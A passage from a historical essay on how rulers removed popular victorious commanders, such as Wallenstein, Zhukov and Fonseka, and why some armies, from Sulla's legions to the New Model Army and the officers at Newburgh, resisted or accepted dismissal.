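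On 24 January Ferdinand had an order drawn up that dismissed Wallenstein, released his officers from their duty to obey him and named the emperor's son as commander. He did not publish it. In early February an envoy showed it to Piccolomini and Aldringen, and probably to Gallas. They hesitated, partly because they expected the army to side with Wallenstein, and their plan to arrest him at Pilsen failed. Gallas left the town on 13 February and Piccolomini on the 17th, and they ordered the regiments to obey them and Aldringen instead. The garrison of Prague, where the plotters had already concentrated troops, was the first to renounce obedience to Wallenstein.

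On 20 February Wallenstein held another signing at Pilsen, and no more than thirty commanders took part. He had told the whole army to assemble at Prague on the 24th, but by then all but the regiments of two close associates had deserted him. He fled to the border town of Eger and on the way ordered Walter Butler, an Irish colonel of dragoons, to join him. Butler and two Scottish officers of the Eger garrison, John Gordon and Walter Leslie, had Wallenstein's closest companions killed at dinner on 25 February. One of Butler's captains, Walter Devereux, then stabbed Wallenstein in his lodgings.

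Ward attributes the three officers' decision to conscience and military honour, but Pert's less flattering account is more convincing. Piccolomini had identified them as willing assassins by the end of January, and Ferdinand rewarded them with titles and estates. Devereux received an estate worth 40,000 florins, and Gallas received land worth 500,000.

Wallenstein had organised the army's finances, so killing him also risked leaving its officers unpaid. In 1633 officers in the Swedish army had threatened to stop fighting and hold conquered territory until they were paid, and the Swedes had to settle their claims with a month's pay and grants of land. Ferdinand avoided this problem by confiscating about 13 million florins' worth of property from Wallenstein and his supporters and using some of it to pay the soldiers' arrears. Pert finds remarkably little backlash in the army.

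Wallenstein may have been indispensable in 1632, but in 1634 the army held together and won without him. That September, under the emperor's son but with Gallas actually directing it, the army crushed the Swedes at Nördlingen. A Spanish prince brought some 15,000 men to help, and Wallenstein had persistently resisted Spanish plans for an army in Germany.

### Zhukov's first disgrace

Zhukov received more credit for defeating Germany than any other Soviet general, and Stalin removed him within about a year of the victory. WW2DB's *1 Jun 1946* records that, at a meeting of the High Military Council, Stalin accused him of plotting and sent him to command the Odessa military district. Marshal Ivan Konev replaced him as commander of the ground forces. *The Fall of Zhukov*, a contemporary analysis, describes Konev as a bitter rival of Zhukov since 1939 and says that Stalin had done his best to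 encourage the hostility. Stalin therefore had a replacement ready who was unlikely to want Zhukov back.

Soviet newspapers did not report Zhukov's transfer. A British correspondent in Moscow heard rumours of it, and heard that the staff officers Zhukov had brought back from Germany were no longer seen there (Otago Daily Times, *Red Army Command*, 1946). If the rumours were right, Stalin also broke up Zhukov's circle, which Lincoln largely failed to do with McClellan's. The party also dropped Zhukov from its Central Committee. He remained in provincial posts for years, but by 1952 his disgrace was over, and in 1955 he became minister of defence.

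### Zhukov's fall in 1957

In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, tried to depose Khrushchev as party leader. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) uses archives and memoirs to show that Zhukov did much to save him. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing people from the leadership, which sounded like a threat. Military planes brought members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow, where Zhukov attacked Khrushchev's opponents with documents about their part in Stalin's killings. Khrushchev rewarded him with full membership of the Presidium.

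Four months later Khrushchev dismissed him. CIA's *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959) sets out the steps:

- On 4 October Zhukov left for an official visit to Yugoslavia, which he or the leadership then extended to Albania.
- On 16 October the army newspaper stressed the party's role in supervising the military.
- By 19 October the Central Committee had sent out a letter criticising political training in the armed forces, without mentioning Zhukov by name.
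- From 22 to 24 October foreign observers saw many senior officers going in and out of the Kremlin in the evenings, and Khrushchev denounced Zhukov to party members from the Moscow garrison at about the same time.
- On 26 October Zhukov landed in Moscow and went straight from the airport to the Kremlin, where the leadership told him that he was no longer minister.
- At the end of the month the Central Committee met and expelled him from its own ranks and from the Presidium.

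e-history.kz's *Marshal of Victory* (2017), which draws on the shorthand record of the Central Committee meeting, calls the garrison meetings a dress rehearsal for a decision that Khrushchev had already made. It adds that someone had drafted the decree in advance and that the organisers had enlisted some 60 senior officers. The main accusations were that Zhukov had weakened party control of the army and built a cult of his own personality. His accusers also produced a school for saboteurs, with about 2,000 trainees, as evidence that he was preparing a private force. Zhukov replied that he had told Khrushchev about the school, and according to the record Khrushchev could not refute him.

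Zhukov's remark during the June crisis that no tank would move without his order did him more harm. In October members of the Central Committee complained that the tanks evidently obeyed the minister of defence and not them. Khrushchev had kept his job because Zhukov could make that claim, which also gave Khrushchev a good reason to want a different minister.

The CIA's analysts doubted that Khrushchev had feared a coup. They thought Zhukov's part in the June crisis had been exaggerated, and they pointed out that party and police agents had penetrated the army at every level. Torigian's archival evidence makes the first argument look weak, but the second is still reasonable. The CIA attributed the dismissal mainly to Zhukov's attempt to control the political officers, who worked in his ministry but also answered to the party. That explanation overlaps with fear of a coup, because these officers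 gave the party its own source of information inside the army, and a minister who controlled them would have found a coup easier, whether or not he wanted one.

At least seven marshals spoke against Zhukov at the Central Committee meeting, and the CIA found no sign that any major commander protested at the party meetings held afterwards. Some had private reasons. Konev attacked Zhukov in *Pravda*, and Rodion Malinovsky, who replaced Zhukov as minister, called him a "fresh-baked Bonaparte", according to Time's *The Fellow Traveler*. Others may have been afraid, since a general who defended Zhukov could expect to be removed too. Konev's colleagues snubbed him at a reception soon afterwards, apparently because they found his attack distasteful. It is unclear whether the leadership moved Zhukov's friends away beforehand. The Press' *Zhukov News Released* (1957) noted that Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky,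 Zhukov's deputy, had left for a command in the Caucasus that month, but Rokossovsky also came out against Zhukov.

Zhukov admitted mistakes and promised to correct them. The party did not put him on trial, and he kept his rank, but he never held another command.

### Fonseka's promotion

Fonseka became commander of the Sri Lankan army in December 2005, when the country had been fighting the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, for more than two decades. President Rajapaksa had doubts about him from the start. The Daily Mirror's *Sarath Fonseka* says every Sri Lankan government had feared a coup since a failed attempt in 1962. It says the president's brother Gotabaya promised to "manage" Fonseka and talked the president out of letting him go after his first year. Rajapaksa then waited until the war was won to remove him.

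The army destroyed the Tigers in May 2009. In July Rajapaksa made Fonseka chief of defence staff, a more senior post with much less authority. Rediff's *Why Lankan war hero Fonseka and Rajapaksa broke up* says that Fonseka took a few days to realise what had happened. He had wanted to remain army chief until the army's 60th anniversary in October, according to GPS Daily. In an annex to his resignation letter, quoted in Deccan Herald (2009), Fonseka blamed agencies for misleading the president with warnings of a possible coup after the victory. He was not a neutral witness, but his explanation fits what is known of Rajapaksa's earlier doubts.

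An empty promotion avoids a public quarrel at first, because the commander can't object without complaining about an honour, but it leaves him free, famous and resentful. Fonseka resigned on 12 November. In his letter, printed in Tamil Guardian's *Fonseka's resignation letter*, he credited the president with political support but attributed the army's success to "my vision, command and leadership". He also asked for a bulletproof car, escort vehicles and trained combat soldiers to protect him for life. The request was reasonable, since the Tigers had nearly killed him with a suicide bomb, but a president who feared a coup may not have wanted to give him a bodyguard of soldiers. Tamil Guardian's *Kicked out of the office* reports that the president's secretary retired him at once, instead of on 1 December as he had asked, and told him to leave his official house. The chief of the air force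 took over his post.

Fonseka was already in politics by then. The Sunday Times, a Sri Lankan paper, revealed that he had consulted opposition parties about the text of his resignation. They backed him for president in January 2010, and he campaigned on his war victory against President Rajapaksa, who was also credited with it. Rajapaksa won by about 58 percent to 40. Fonseka had lost command of the army six months before the election and left the service in November, so voters decided only who would be president.

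Military police arrested Fonseka two weeks after the election. Courts martial stripped him of his rank for engaging in politics while in uniform and sentenced him to 30 months in prison over army contracts. Rajapaksa released him in May 2012. Maithripala Sirisena, after defeating Rajapaksa in 2015, pardoned Fonseka, restored his rank and made him the country's first field marshal.

### What the methods had in common

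| | Secrecy | Separation from the troops | Whose agreement the ruler had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taizu | A private conversation | The generals resigned the guard commands | The commanders' own |
| Ferdinand, 1634 | An unpublished order | Officers took the troops away | Three senior generals, then the garrisons |
| Khrushchev | Meetings during Zhukov's trip | Zhukov was abroad | The party leadership and the marshals |
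| Rajapaksa | A promotion that hid a demotion | A post without direct command | His brother and the new army chief |

Secrecy was useful mainly because it gave the ruler time to talk to other people first. Ferdinand's order would have been useless on 24 January, when his own generals still thought the army would follow Wallenstein. Three weeks later the generals had spread the news from garrison to garrison, and each commander who changed sides made it riskier for the next to stay loyal to Wallenstein. The oaths the officers swore together at Pilsen were meant to assure them that everyone would stand by him, but were of little use once the officers had gone back to their separate posts.

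Distance from the troops mattered less than these agreements. Wallenstein was with his army when he lost control of it. Zhukov was in Albania, but he would probably have lost in Moscow too, because the party leadership and so many marshals were against him. His absence did keep him from speaking to the marshals one by one before they committed themselves. Musharraf was also abroad in 1999, but his generals stood by him.

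The subordinates also agreed more readily because they stood to gain, and officers who expect a promotion or an estate have less reason to ask whether the charges are true. Gallas became second-in-command of the imperial armies, Konev and Malinovsky each took one of Zhukov's former jobs, and Butler, Gordon and Leslie became counts.

### The cost of removing commanders this way

Commanders who hear of such a removal learn its warning signs. A foreign visit, a grander title or an unexplained meeting of colleagues may be harmless, or may be the first step in removing them. A commander who waits for proof will probably have lost his troops by the time it comes. He therefore has a reason to act early, even if he has never wanted power, and the ruler, knowing this, has a reason to act earlier still. In formal models, this is a commitment problem, because neither man can credibly promise to leave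 the other alone.

Wallenstein is the clearest example. His dismissal in 1630 gave him a reason to demand greater powers in 1632 and to extract an oath from his officers in 1634. The oath persuaded Ferdinand to get rid of him. Wallenstein may or may not have planned treason before, but he moved closer to it as his army deserted him, and he asked the Swedish side to send cavalry to the Bohemian frontier. Bernard of Weimar, their commander there, suspected a trick and did not move in time.

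A commander may also decline to move against a ruler, as Zhukov did. By June 1957 he had already been disgraced once, and he had the army's support while the party leadership was divided. He used his position to rescue Khrushchev and then went abroad. A later Soviet marshal could reasonably have concluded that saving the party leader was a poor way to protect his own job. According to e-history.kz, Khrushchev telephoned Zhukov in 1964 and acknowledged that others had slandered him, because Khrushchev again needed the support of a national hero. But Zhukov no longer commanded any troops. That October, Khrushchev's colleagues prepared his removal while he was away from Moscow, and the army did not rescue him.

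Fear of punishment also makes a peaceful exit harder to arrange. Taizu's generals could believe they would be safe after resigning. A few days before his death, Wallenstein sent his cousin to Emperor Ferdinand to offer to give up his command if nobody used force against him. By the time the offer arrived, Ferdinand had authorised the generals to take Wallenstein dead or alive.

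## Victorious commanders and armies that could not be removed

Wallenstein lost his army in a few weeks because one officer after another decided it was safer to obey the emperor. Nearly all of Lucius Cornelius Sulla's senior officers deserted him in 88 BC, but his soldiers stayed and marched on Rome with him. In 1647 the New Model Army refused to let the English Parliament disband it, although its general had told the soldiers to stop organising. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who ran Germany's war effort from 1916, forced out the chancellor by threatening to resign, without having to disobey anyone. The American officers who talked of defying Congress at Newburgh in 1783 had much the same grievances as the New Model Army, but they backed down within days.

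### Sulla and the two tribunes

Sulla had just distinguished himself in Rome's war against its Italian allies when King Mithridates of Pontus invaded Bithynia, in what is now Turkey. Sulla was one of the year's two consuls and drew the command against Mithridates by lot. Gaius Marius, a far more famous general who had been consul six times, wanted it too. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, he expected the war to be easy and lucrative. Marius made a bargain with Publius Sulpicius, who could propose laws as a tribune of the people. Sulpicius brought men with hidden daggers to the forum, drove off the consuls and passed a law that gave newly enfranchised Italians much more voting power. The voters then transferred Sulla's command to Marius.

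Sulla was with his army of some 35,000 men in Campania, south of Rome, when he heard that Marius was to replace him. He called the soldiers together, complained of how Marius and Sulpicius had treated him, and told them to be ready to obey his orders. Appian says that Sulla did not dare to mention civil war, but that the soldiers understood and told him to lead them to Rome. They were looking forward to plunder in Asia and feared that Marius would take other men instead. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, thinks that Sulla planted this fear with a hint.

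The attempt to remove Sulla failed when his soldiers stoned to death the two military tribunes Marius had sent from Rome to take over the army (Plutarch, *Life of Sulla* 9). Marius had a law behind him and a better reputation than Sulla, but he sent the two officers into a camp of six legions without first finding anyone there who would help them. He might have won the soldiers over by promising to take them to Asia himself, but neither Appian nor Plutarch mentions such an offer.

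All of Sulla's senior officers except one quaestor, a junior magistrate, then left for Rome because they refused to lead an army against their own country. The legions marched anyway, and the centurions, who led the soldiers from day to day, presumably stayed. So Sulla could not have been removed the way Ferdinand II and Khrushchev each removed a commander, by winning over the officers just below him.

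The Senate sent two praetors to forbid the advance. The soldiers broke the rods that symbolised the praetors' authority, tore off their official togas and sent them home. Plutarch writes that Sulla wavered while his men were eager to go. That may be true, but Plutarch often used Sulla's memoirs, and Sulla had good reason to present himself as reluctant. The other consul, Quintus Pompeius, whose son had been killed by Sulpicius's followers, also joined the march. With both of Rome's chief magistrates in the army, the soldiers could tell themselves that they were defending the lawful government against a mob.

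When Sulla was a few miles from the city, envoys told him that the Senate had voted to restore his rights. He promised to stop and make camp, waited for them to leave, and then sent men to seize a gate. Marius had no army in Rome. He armed what men he could and offered freedom to any slaves who would fight for him, but none did. After winning, Sulla had about a dozen of his opponents outlawed, annulled Sulpicius's laws and sent his army back to Campania. The next year he left to fight Mithridates.

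Other armies soon followed the example. The Romans sent Quintus Pompeius to replace Gnaeus Pompeius Strabo as commander of an army in Italy. Strabo received him politely and stepped aside, but shortly afterwards a crowd of soldiers killed the new commander. Strabo returned, expressed indignation and resumed command. An ancient summary of Livy's history says that he had arranged the murder. In 87 BC the Senate deposed another consul, Cinna, who went to the army at Capua, tore his clothes and threw himself on the ground. The soldiers picked him up and told him he was still consul, and Appian adds that their officers swore an oath to support him.

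### Parliament tries to disband its army

The New Model Army had won the English Civil War for Parliament by the summer of 1646. Sir Thomas Fairfax commanded it, and Oliver Cromwell, who was also a member of Parliament, led its cavalry. The country could hardly afford to keep the army. In February and March 1647 Parliament voted to send 12,600 of Fairfax's men to reconquer Ireland, keep some troops in England and disband the rest, according to the historian Firth (1901) in *Politics and the Army in the English Civil War Part 1*. Parliament was trying to remove an army rather than a commander, but it faced the same difficulty of making armed victors give up their power.

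The soldiers accepted that much of the army would have to be disbanded, but they wanted their pay first. The RAPC Association's *Notes on Army Pay 1642 to 1711* puts the infantry's pay at 18 weeks in arrears and the cavalry's at 42. Parliament offered eight weeks' pay. The soldiers also wanted legal protection for what they had done in the war. *An Army so Provoked* (Eldred, 2009) explains that many had taken horses on their officers' orders, and that horse theft was a hanging offence. Local courts had already begun to try soldiers for such acts.

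In March some officers circulated a polite petition for arrears, indemnity and support for widows and the maimed. The House of Commons ordered Fairfax to suppress it, and on 30 March declared that anyone who kept promoting it was an enemy to the state. Eldred finds that army pamphlets mentioned this insult more often than any other grievance. The declaration gained Parliament nothing, and it made soldiers who were already worried about their pay fear prosecution too.

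### How the soldiers organised

At first most officers tried to stay neutral, so the soldiers acted without them. In April troopers from eight cavalry regiments drew up a joint letter to their generals. By mid-May the troops and companies had chosen representatives called Agitators, a word that then meant agents. Each foot soldier gave fourpence towards the cost of the Agitators' meeting. Friends in London told the Agitators how Parliament had voted almost as soon as it happened. They planned to get a printing press, seize the artillery at Oxford and intercept the £7,000 that Parliament was sending to pay off the first regiment.

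Fairfax ordered the soldiers to stop meeting, but by then they had a council and a plan. On 25 May the Commons fixed separate dates and places for disbanding the regiments. Dividing an army before dismissing it can work well, but Parliament had not yet satisfied any of the soldiers. It also announced its plan a week ahead, and the soldiers were in constant touch with each other. The Agitators wrote to the regiments, "Resolve neither to take monie nor march one from another." On 29 May Fairfax's council of war voted 84 to 7 to bring the whole army together instead. He told Parliament that he had to "yield something out of order" to prevent something worse.

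Parliament's commissioners reached Chelmsford on 31 May to disband Fairfax's own regiment of foot, and learned that it had marched off two hours earlier. The next day they sent three officers after it to read out Parliament's votes. The soldiers called the officers enemies, asked why they had brought "two-penny pamphletts", and took the ammunition wagons. After that, other regiments knew they would not be resisting alone. On 3 June a junior officer, George Joyce, rode to Holdenby House with about 500 horsemen and seized King Charles I, whom Parliament was holding there under guards who sympathised with the army.

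Cromwell's enemies claimed that he had secretly organised all this while assuring the Commons that the army would disband. Firth shows that the Agitators did not think so, since they later complained that the leading officers had opposed them at the start. The record of the May meetings also shows Cromwell urging officers to give their men a good opinion of Parliament. He joined the revolt in early June, when he feared that his opponents would bring in a Scottish army. He probably approved of securing the king at Holdenby, though he always denied having ordered Joyce to take the king away. Dismissing a general would therefore not have solved Parliament's problem. In 1862 McClellan told his angry soldiers to obey, and they did. Fairfax gave much the same advice in 1647, but his soldiers were already taking orders from men they had elected.

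### Would money have been enough?

The commissioners at Chelmsford reported that many soldiers cared only about money, and that four months' pay would have satisfied them. Firth prints their report without disputing it. But in *Ian Gentles on The New Model Army*, the historian told Willes that the army had received nearly all its current pay for the six months before April 1647. He thinks the unsecured older arrears mattered, but that Parliament's religious and political policies and its attacks on the army's honour did much to drive the revolt.

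Both may be right about different people. The Agitators who wrote the pamphlets wanted more than money, but they needed ordinary soldiers to refuse to go home, and a good cash offer in May might have persuaded many of them to leave. Parliament could not have paid all the arrears, which Eldred puts at several million pounds, about four times the government's annual revenue. But eight weeks' pay was a very low offer, and the soldiers themselves suggested using cathedral property and forest land as security for the rest.

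By June, money alone would no longer have been enough. In *A solemn Engagement of the Army*, which the regiments adopted on 5 June, they promised to disband "cheerfully" once their grievances were settled and they were safe from prosecution. A council of generals, with two officers and two soldiers from each regiment, would decide whether the terms were good enough. Until then, they would not let anyone disband or divide them.

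The soldiers saw that Parliament could not credibly commit to protecting them after they disbanded. It could pass an indemnity while the army was together, but the same hostile politicians would still be in power after the soldiers had scattered, and a country jury might read the law differently. So the army demanded the removal of eleven members of Parliament whom it blamed for the quarrel, which turned a dispute over the safety of discharged soldiers into one over who should govern.

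### The army takes London

Parliament tried to counterbalance the army by paying soldiers to desert and building a rival force around the London militia. By Eldred's figures, only 7 percent of the officers and 4 percent of the men left or lost their places. Through late June and July, Parliament gave way whenever the army came near London and grew defiant when it withdrew.

At the end of July a crowd attacked Parliament, and many members fled to the army for protection. Those who stayed needed a general for the City's forces. *Diary of Ralph Josselin* records on 29 July that Philip Skippon had refused the command and Edward Massey had taken it. Skippon was the army's infantry commander and a hero to Londoners, so he was the one man who might have divided the soldiers' loyalties. Fairfax could now say that he was rescuing Parliament, and in a letter printed in British History Online's *House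 of Lords Journal Volume 9* he justified the march on the capital by the "late Violence" against both houses. The army entered London on 6 August without a fight.

Fighting against the royalists broke out again in 1648, and the army won again. Its leaders now wanted to put the king on trial, while most of the Commons wanted a treaty with him. The army sent Parliament its demands in November, but members referred its request for back pay to a committee and went on discussing the king's answers (Larminie, 2018, *No deal*). On 5 December, with soldiers already in London, they voted to keep pursuing a settlement.

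The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood on the stairs to the chamber with a list of names. According to UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge*, his men arrested 45 members and excluded another 186, and 86 more left in protest. This reduced the Commons to barely 200. Henry Ireton, Cromwell's son-in-law, had intended to dissolve Parliament. Woolrych, in *Pride's Purge*, says that friendly members persuaded him to purge it instead by promising that it would soon dissolve itself.

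The remaining members, known as the Rump, had the king tried and executed but did not dissolve themselves. In 1651 Cromwell won the last major battle of the civil wars at Worcester, and the army again pressed for elections or a new assembly. On 20 April 1653 he lost patience, told the members they had sat too long, and called in musketeers to clear the chamber, as History of Parliament's *Forcing Parliament…* (2013) recounts. By the end of the year he was Lord Protector. When he died, his son Richard, who had little military experience, succeeded him but lasted less than a year. Army officers forced Richard to dissolve Parliament and then resign, according to History of Parliament's *The ‘Interruption’ of Parliament and the quest for political settlement, October 1659* (2019).

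### Why the same army disbanded in 1660

The government of the restored king, Charles II, disbanded the army thirteen years after Parliament first tried to do so. By then the army had about 50,000 men. Appleby, in *Cromwell's Whelps*, gives much of the credit to George Monck, the army's commander-in-chief. Monck had always paid his own regiments regularly, and in 1660 he presented himself as the champion of every soldier's right to back pay and indemnity. He also dismissed hostile officers and promoted men who would accept the king. Gentles adds that Monck had to keep his negotiations with Charles secret because his officers would have risen against him if they had known.

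Charles promised before his return that the soldiers would get their back pay. Parliament passed eight Acts to raise the money, and paying off the forces in Britain cost over £835,000. Where taxpayers were slow, the government quartered unpaid regiments on them until they paid. The most violent reaction was Venner's rising, a small revolt by religious radicals in London in January 1661, and no army came to its aid.

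The settlement soon became less generous. The government quietly discharged the wounded soldiers and pensioners from two military hospitals, searched veterans' houses for weapons and shipped about 4,500 men to fight for Portugal, where most of them died. So the soldiers of 1647 had been right to fear what might happen once they stopped acting together.

More than money had changed since 1647. By 1660 the army had lost most of its political allies, and the country was tired of military rule. Gentles says that at least 30 percent of the officers resigned rather than serve the king, although this meant giving up their arrears. But most of the soldiers took their pay and went home. They trusted their commander, who told them that the terms were good.

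### Ludendorff's last trump

Germany's generals gained power over their government in 1917 without moving troops against it. Hindenburg had become a national hero in August 1914, when he and Ludendorff, his chief of staff, destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg. The USAF Academy Department of History considers his reputation exaggerated, but says that by 1916 he had used it to gain near-dictatorial powers.

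After the German attack on Verdun failed, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, supported giving Paul von Hindenburg the supreme command in place of Erich von Falkenhayn. The chancellor had no formal means of intervening in military matters, according to 1914-1918-online's *Bethmann Hollweg, Theobald von*, and once the two heroes, Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, were in charge, he could not recover his authority. Early in 1917 they got the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, to approve unrestricted submarine warfare over the chancellor's objections, which soon brought the United States into the war.

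In *Erich Ludendorff vs. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg (July 1917)*, Mertz von Quirnheim describes from inside the generals' headquarters at Kreuznach how they got rid of Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg. On 6 July 1917 Matthias Erzberger, a member of the German parliament, proposed a peace without annexations. One of Ludendorff's officers brought the news and said it was high time for the chancellor to go. The generals took a train to Berlin in high spirits to demand his dismissal. But the Kaiser spoke to the chancellor first, received the generals curtly and ordered them to return to Kreuznach and stay there.

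Civilian control was still working then, and the generals obeyed the order. Ludendorff next asked to be relieved of his post, a move Mertz calls his "last trump", and Hindenburg joined him. The Kaiser was furious and summoned them both. Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser that he could not remain chancellor if the generals resigned, and Georg Michaelis replaced him on 13 July.

Besides the generals' threat to resign, Bethmann Hollweg's weakness in the Reichstag contributed to his fall. Austria-Forum's *The First World War* notes that he had lost support there, and *Who's Who*, a short online biography, describes conservatives and socialists alike working against him. A chancellor with a solid majority might have told the Kaiser to accept the resignations. Still, the generals failed when they asked for his removal on 7 July and succeeded five days later, after adding the threat.

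Threatening to resign has advantages over a coup for a popular general. It is legal, so his officers do not have to choose between him and the constitution. He loses nothing if it works, and his superior has to guess whether he means it. Mertz thought it did not matter whether the generals were serious. The Kaiser could have accepted both resignations with a signature, but he would have had to explain to a hungry country, in the third year of the war, why its two most trusted soldiers had gone. He also had no replacement the public would have trusted as much.

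The threat to resign works only as long as the ruler believes that losing the general would be worse than giving in. In 1918 Ludendorff's offensives on the Western Front failed, and in late September he told the government that it must ask for an armistice at once. A few weeks later he wanted to fight on. On 26 October he offered his resignation again, and this time the Kaiser accepted it. Ludendorff had asked for the armistice himself, so hardly anyone still thought he could win the war. Hindenburg also offered to resign, but the Kaiser told him to stay, and he did. His fame outlasted the defeat, and Germans elected him president in 1925.

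### Caesar, Napoleon and Algeria's frontier army

Julius Caesar's case resembles Sulla's, except that Caesar had more to fear from going home. He had conquered Gaul, and his enemies had said they would prosecute him once he left office, though historians dispute how serious the danger was. In December 50 BC the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that Caesar and his rival Pompey should both give up their commands, but Caesar's opponents ignored the vote. In January they got the Senate to order Caesar alone to dismiss his army. He crossed into Italy with a single legion, and Pompey, whose best troops were in Spain, abandoned Rome. Caesar's ablest lieutenant, Labienus, went over to Pompey, but the soldiers stayed with Caesar, as Sulla's had stayed with him.

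The Directory, France's five-man executive, did not try to remove Napoleon Bonaparte when he left his army in Egypt without permission in August 1799, though it could have treated this as desertion. Crowds cheered him on his way to Paris, and one of the directors, Emmanuel Sieyès, was looking for a general to help him overthrow the constitution. On 9 November the upper house gave Napoleon command of the troops around the capital, so he did not need an army from the front. The next day, when deputies in the lower house shouted for him to be outlawed, soldiers cleared them out with bayonets.

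Algeria's provisional government dismissed Houari Boumédiène, the chief of staff of the liberation army, on 30 June 1962, days before independence from France. His best-equipped troops had spent much of the war in Tunisia and Morocco, outside the fortified lines the French had built along Algeria's borders. The guerrillas inside Algeria had a better claim to the victory, but the war had worn them down and they were divided. Boumédiène ignored his dismissal and allied himself with a popular politician, Ahmed Ben Bella. In September his army fought its way past rival guerrilla units and entered Algiers. Ben Bella became head of the government, and in 1965 Boumédiène overthrew him. An army that is the strongest force left when the fighting stops can be impossible to dismiss, even if it does not have most of the credit for the victory.

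### Newburgh, 1783

In early 1783 the main American army was camped near Newburgh, New York, waiting for news of peace with Britain. Congress owed its officers back pay, had not settled their accounts for food and clothing, and had not properly provided for their pensions. Journal of the American Revolution's *The Mutiny of 1783* (2024) says some people have described what followed as a carefully planned coup with support inside the government. Some politicians found the officers' anger useful because they wanted the states to let Congress collect a 5 percent duty on imports. Macmillan's *Continental Officers Threaten Confederation* says these politicians quietly encouraged the officers' threats.

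On 10 March George Washington, the commander-in-chief, received an anonymous call for a meeting of officers the next day, along with an address, which Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address* reprints. The writer urged the officers to appeal to the government's fears instead of its justice. If peace came, they should refuse to give up their arms. If the war went on, they should march off to "some unsettled country", where he hoped Washington would lead them, and leave Congress undefended. He said they had to act at once because they would lose their strength when they went home, and their threats would then be "as empty as your entreaties now". The New Model Army had also feared losing its strength once its soldiers went home.

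Washington cancelled the meeting, informed Congress and called his own meeting for the 15th, where he appeared unexpectedly. In his speech (*George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*), he reminded the officers that he had been with them from the beginning and promised to do everything he properly could to get them justice. He told them that if they withdrew into the wilderness, they would be deserting their own wives, children and farms. He called both of the writer's proposals a "physical impossibility", but said it would be imprudent to give his reasons. According to a well-known story, he then put on spectacles to read a letter and apologised for having grown almost blind in the army's service. Many of the officers wept, and the plan collapsed.

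Washington's character mattered. Before the meeting he wrote to Alexander Hamilton that he had to rescue the officers from "a gulf of civil horror", and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. He also acted sooner than Fairfax, who told his soldiers to stop meeting after they had spent weeks building an organisation. Washington reached his officers before their first meeting. The anonymous writer had hoped Washington would lead them, and officers willing to defy Congress may have been unwilling to defy him too.

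Even a more ambitious general would have had difficulty. Congress was in Philadelphia, well over a hundred miles away, and the British still held New York City. Congress also had very little money to seize and could not levy taxes, so an army that captured it would still have had to extract its pay from thirteen states. Parliament in 1647 was short of money too, but it controlled heavy national taxes, and whoever controlled London could hope to control those taxes. *Newburgh Addresses*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions rumours of a march on Philadelphia but says it is unclear how far the officers would have gone.

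Washington kept his promise to lobby for the officers. Congress agreed to give them five years' full pay in place of the pensions it had promised, and Hattem and Horecny, in *Newburgh Conspiracy*, give him much of the credit. But the settlement was poor. Congress had no cash, so it issued certificates that quickly lost value, and a little money from the states arrived only after the army had begun to break up, according to Macmillan's *The War Debt and the Newburgh Conspiracy*. The anonymous writer had been right about how Congress would treat the officers. They had calmed down before anyone paid them because they believed Washington when he said he would press their case.

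In June 1783, several hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting, and its members moved to Princeton. These soldiers were much less formidable than the army at Newburgh, but they were right outside Congress, and Washington was not there to stop them.

Washington resigned his commission before Congress on 23 December 1783, as Machiavelli had advised victorious captains to do if they would not seize power. By then the British had left and most of his soldiers had gone home, so he no longer had much of an army to seize power with. His refusal in March, when the army was still together and angry, is stronger evidence of his character.

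### What separates the failures from the successes

| | Did the troops share the grievance? | Was there force near the capital? | Was there an accepted replacement? | Did removal threaten anyone's safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulla, 88 BC | Yes, over plunder | Yes | No. The soldiers rejected Marius | Yes. His enemies were killing his friends |
| New Model Army, 1647 | Yes, over pay and prosecution | Yes | No. Skippon refused | Yes. Soldiers feared the courts |
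| Hindenburg and Ludendorff, 1917 | No sign of it | They did not need it | No | No |
| Newburgh, 1783 | Yes, over pay | No | Nobody tried to replace Washington | Little sign of it |
| New Model Army, 1660 | Much less, once pay was coming | Yes | Yes. Monck was already in command | Less. The king had promised indemnity |
| MacArthur, 1951 | No sign of it | No | Yes. Ridgway | No |

A grievance shared by the troops seems to be the main reason armies openly resist. McClellan's men were sorry to lose him in 1862, but they kept their pay, their rations and their places in the army. Sulla's men thought they would miss out on a campaign, and Fairfax's men thought they would lose months of wages and might be hanged. Soldiers who expect to suffer from their general's removal, or from being removed themselves, have their own interests to defend by mutinying, while those who only admire him would be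 risking their lives for his career.

Being close to the capital made resistance easier but did not cause it. McClellan's army was within a few days' march of Washington when Lincoln dismissed him, and it did not march on the city. Distance probably did help Congress in March 1783, since officers marching on it would have had time to reconsider on the way. It also gave Truman less reason to fear resistance.

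The lack of an accepted replacement was enough by itself to protect Hindenburg and Ludendorff. They had no mutinous soldiers and faced no punishment, but the Kaiser did not believe he could fight the war without them. This protection can disappear quickly, as Ludendorff found. Marius's case shows that a replacement also has to be acceptable to the troops. No Roman had a greater military reputation than Marius, but Sulla's soldiers judged him by whether he would take them to Asia.

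A peaceful settlement is harder when commanders or soldiers fear for their safety, because they cannot be sure the government will keep its promises once they give up their power. Caesar faced this commitment problem alone, and some 21,000 soldiers faced it together in 1647. Paying old debts does not protect anyone from later prosecution. In 1660 the soldiers had an indemnity, a king who needed calm, and a general of their own to vouch for the terms. They disbanded, and the government later broke its promises to many of them.

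Parliament created much of its own trouble in 1647. It insulted the soldiers before disarming them, and it set the dates for disbanding before making an offer they would accept. Marius made a similar mistake when he took over Sulla's command without offering the army anything. More care would not have guaranteed success in either case, but both tried to take power from armed men before finding out what those men stood to lose.

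## Formal models of loyalty and removal

Sulla's legions and Fairfax's regiments disobeyed when they expected to lose more by obeying. Political scientists have tried to model this kind of reasoning as games in which a ruler and a commander each choose what serves them best, given what the other is likely to do. The games are too simple to predict what a particular general will do, but they help show which circumstances should affect these choices, and in which direction.

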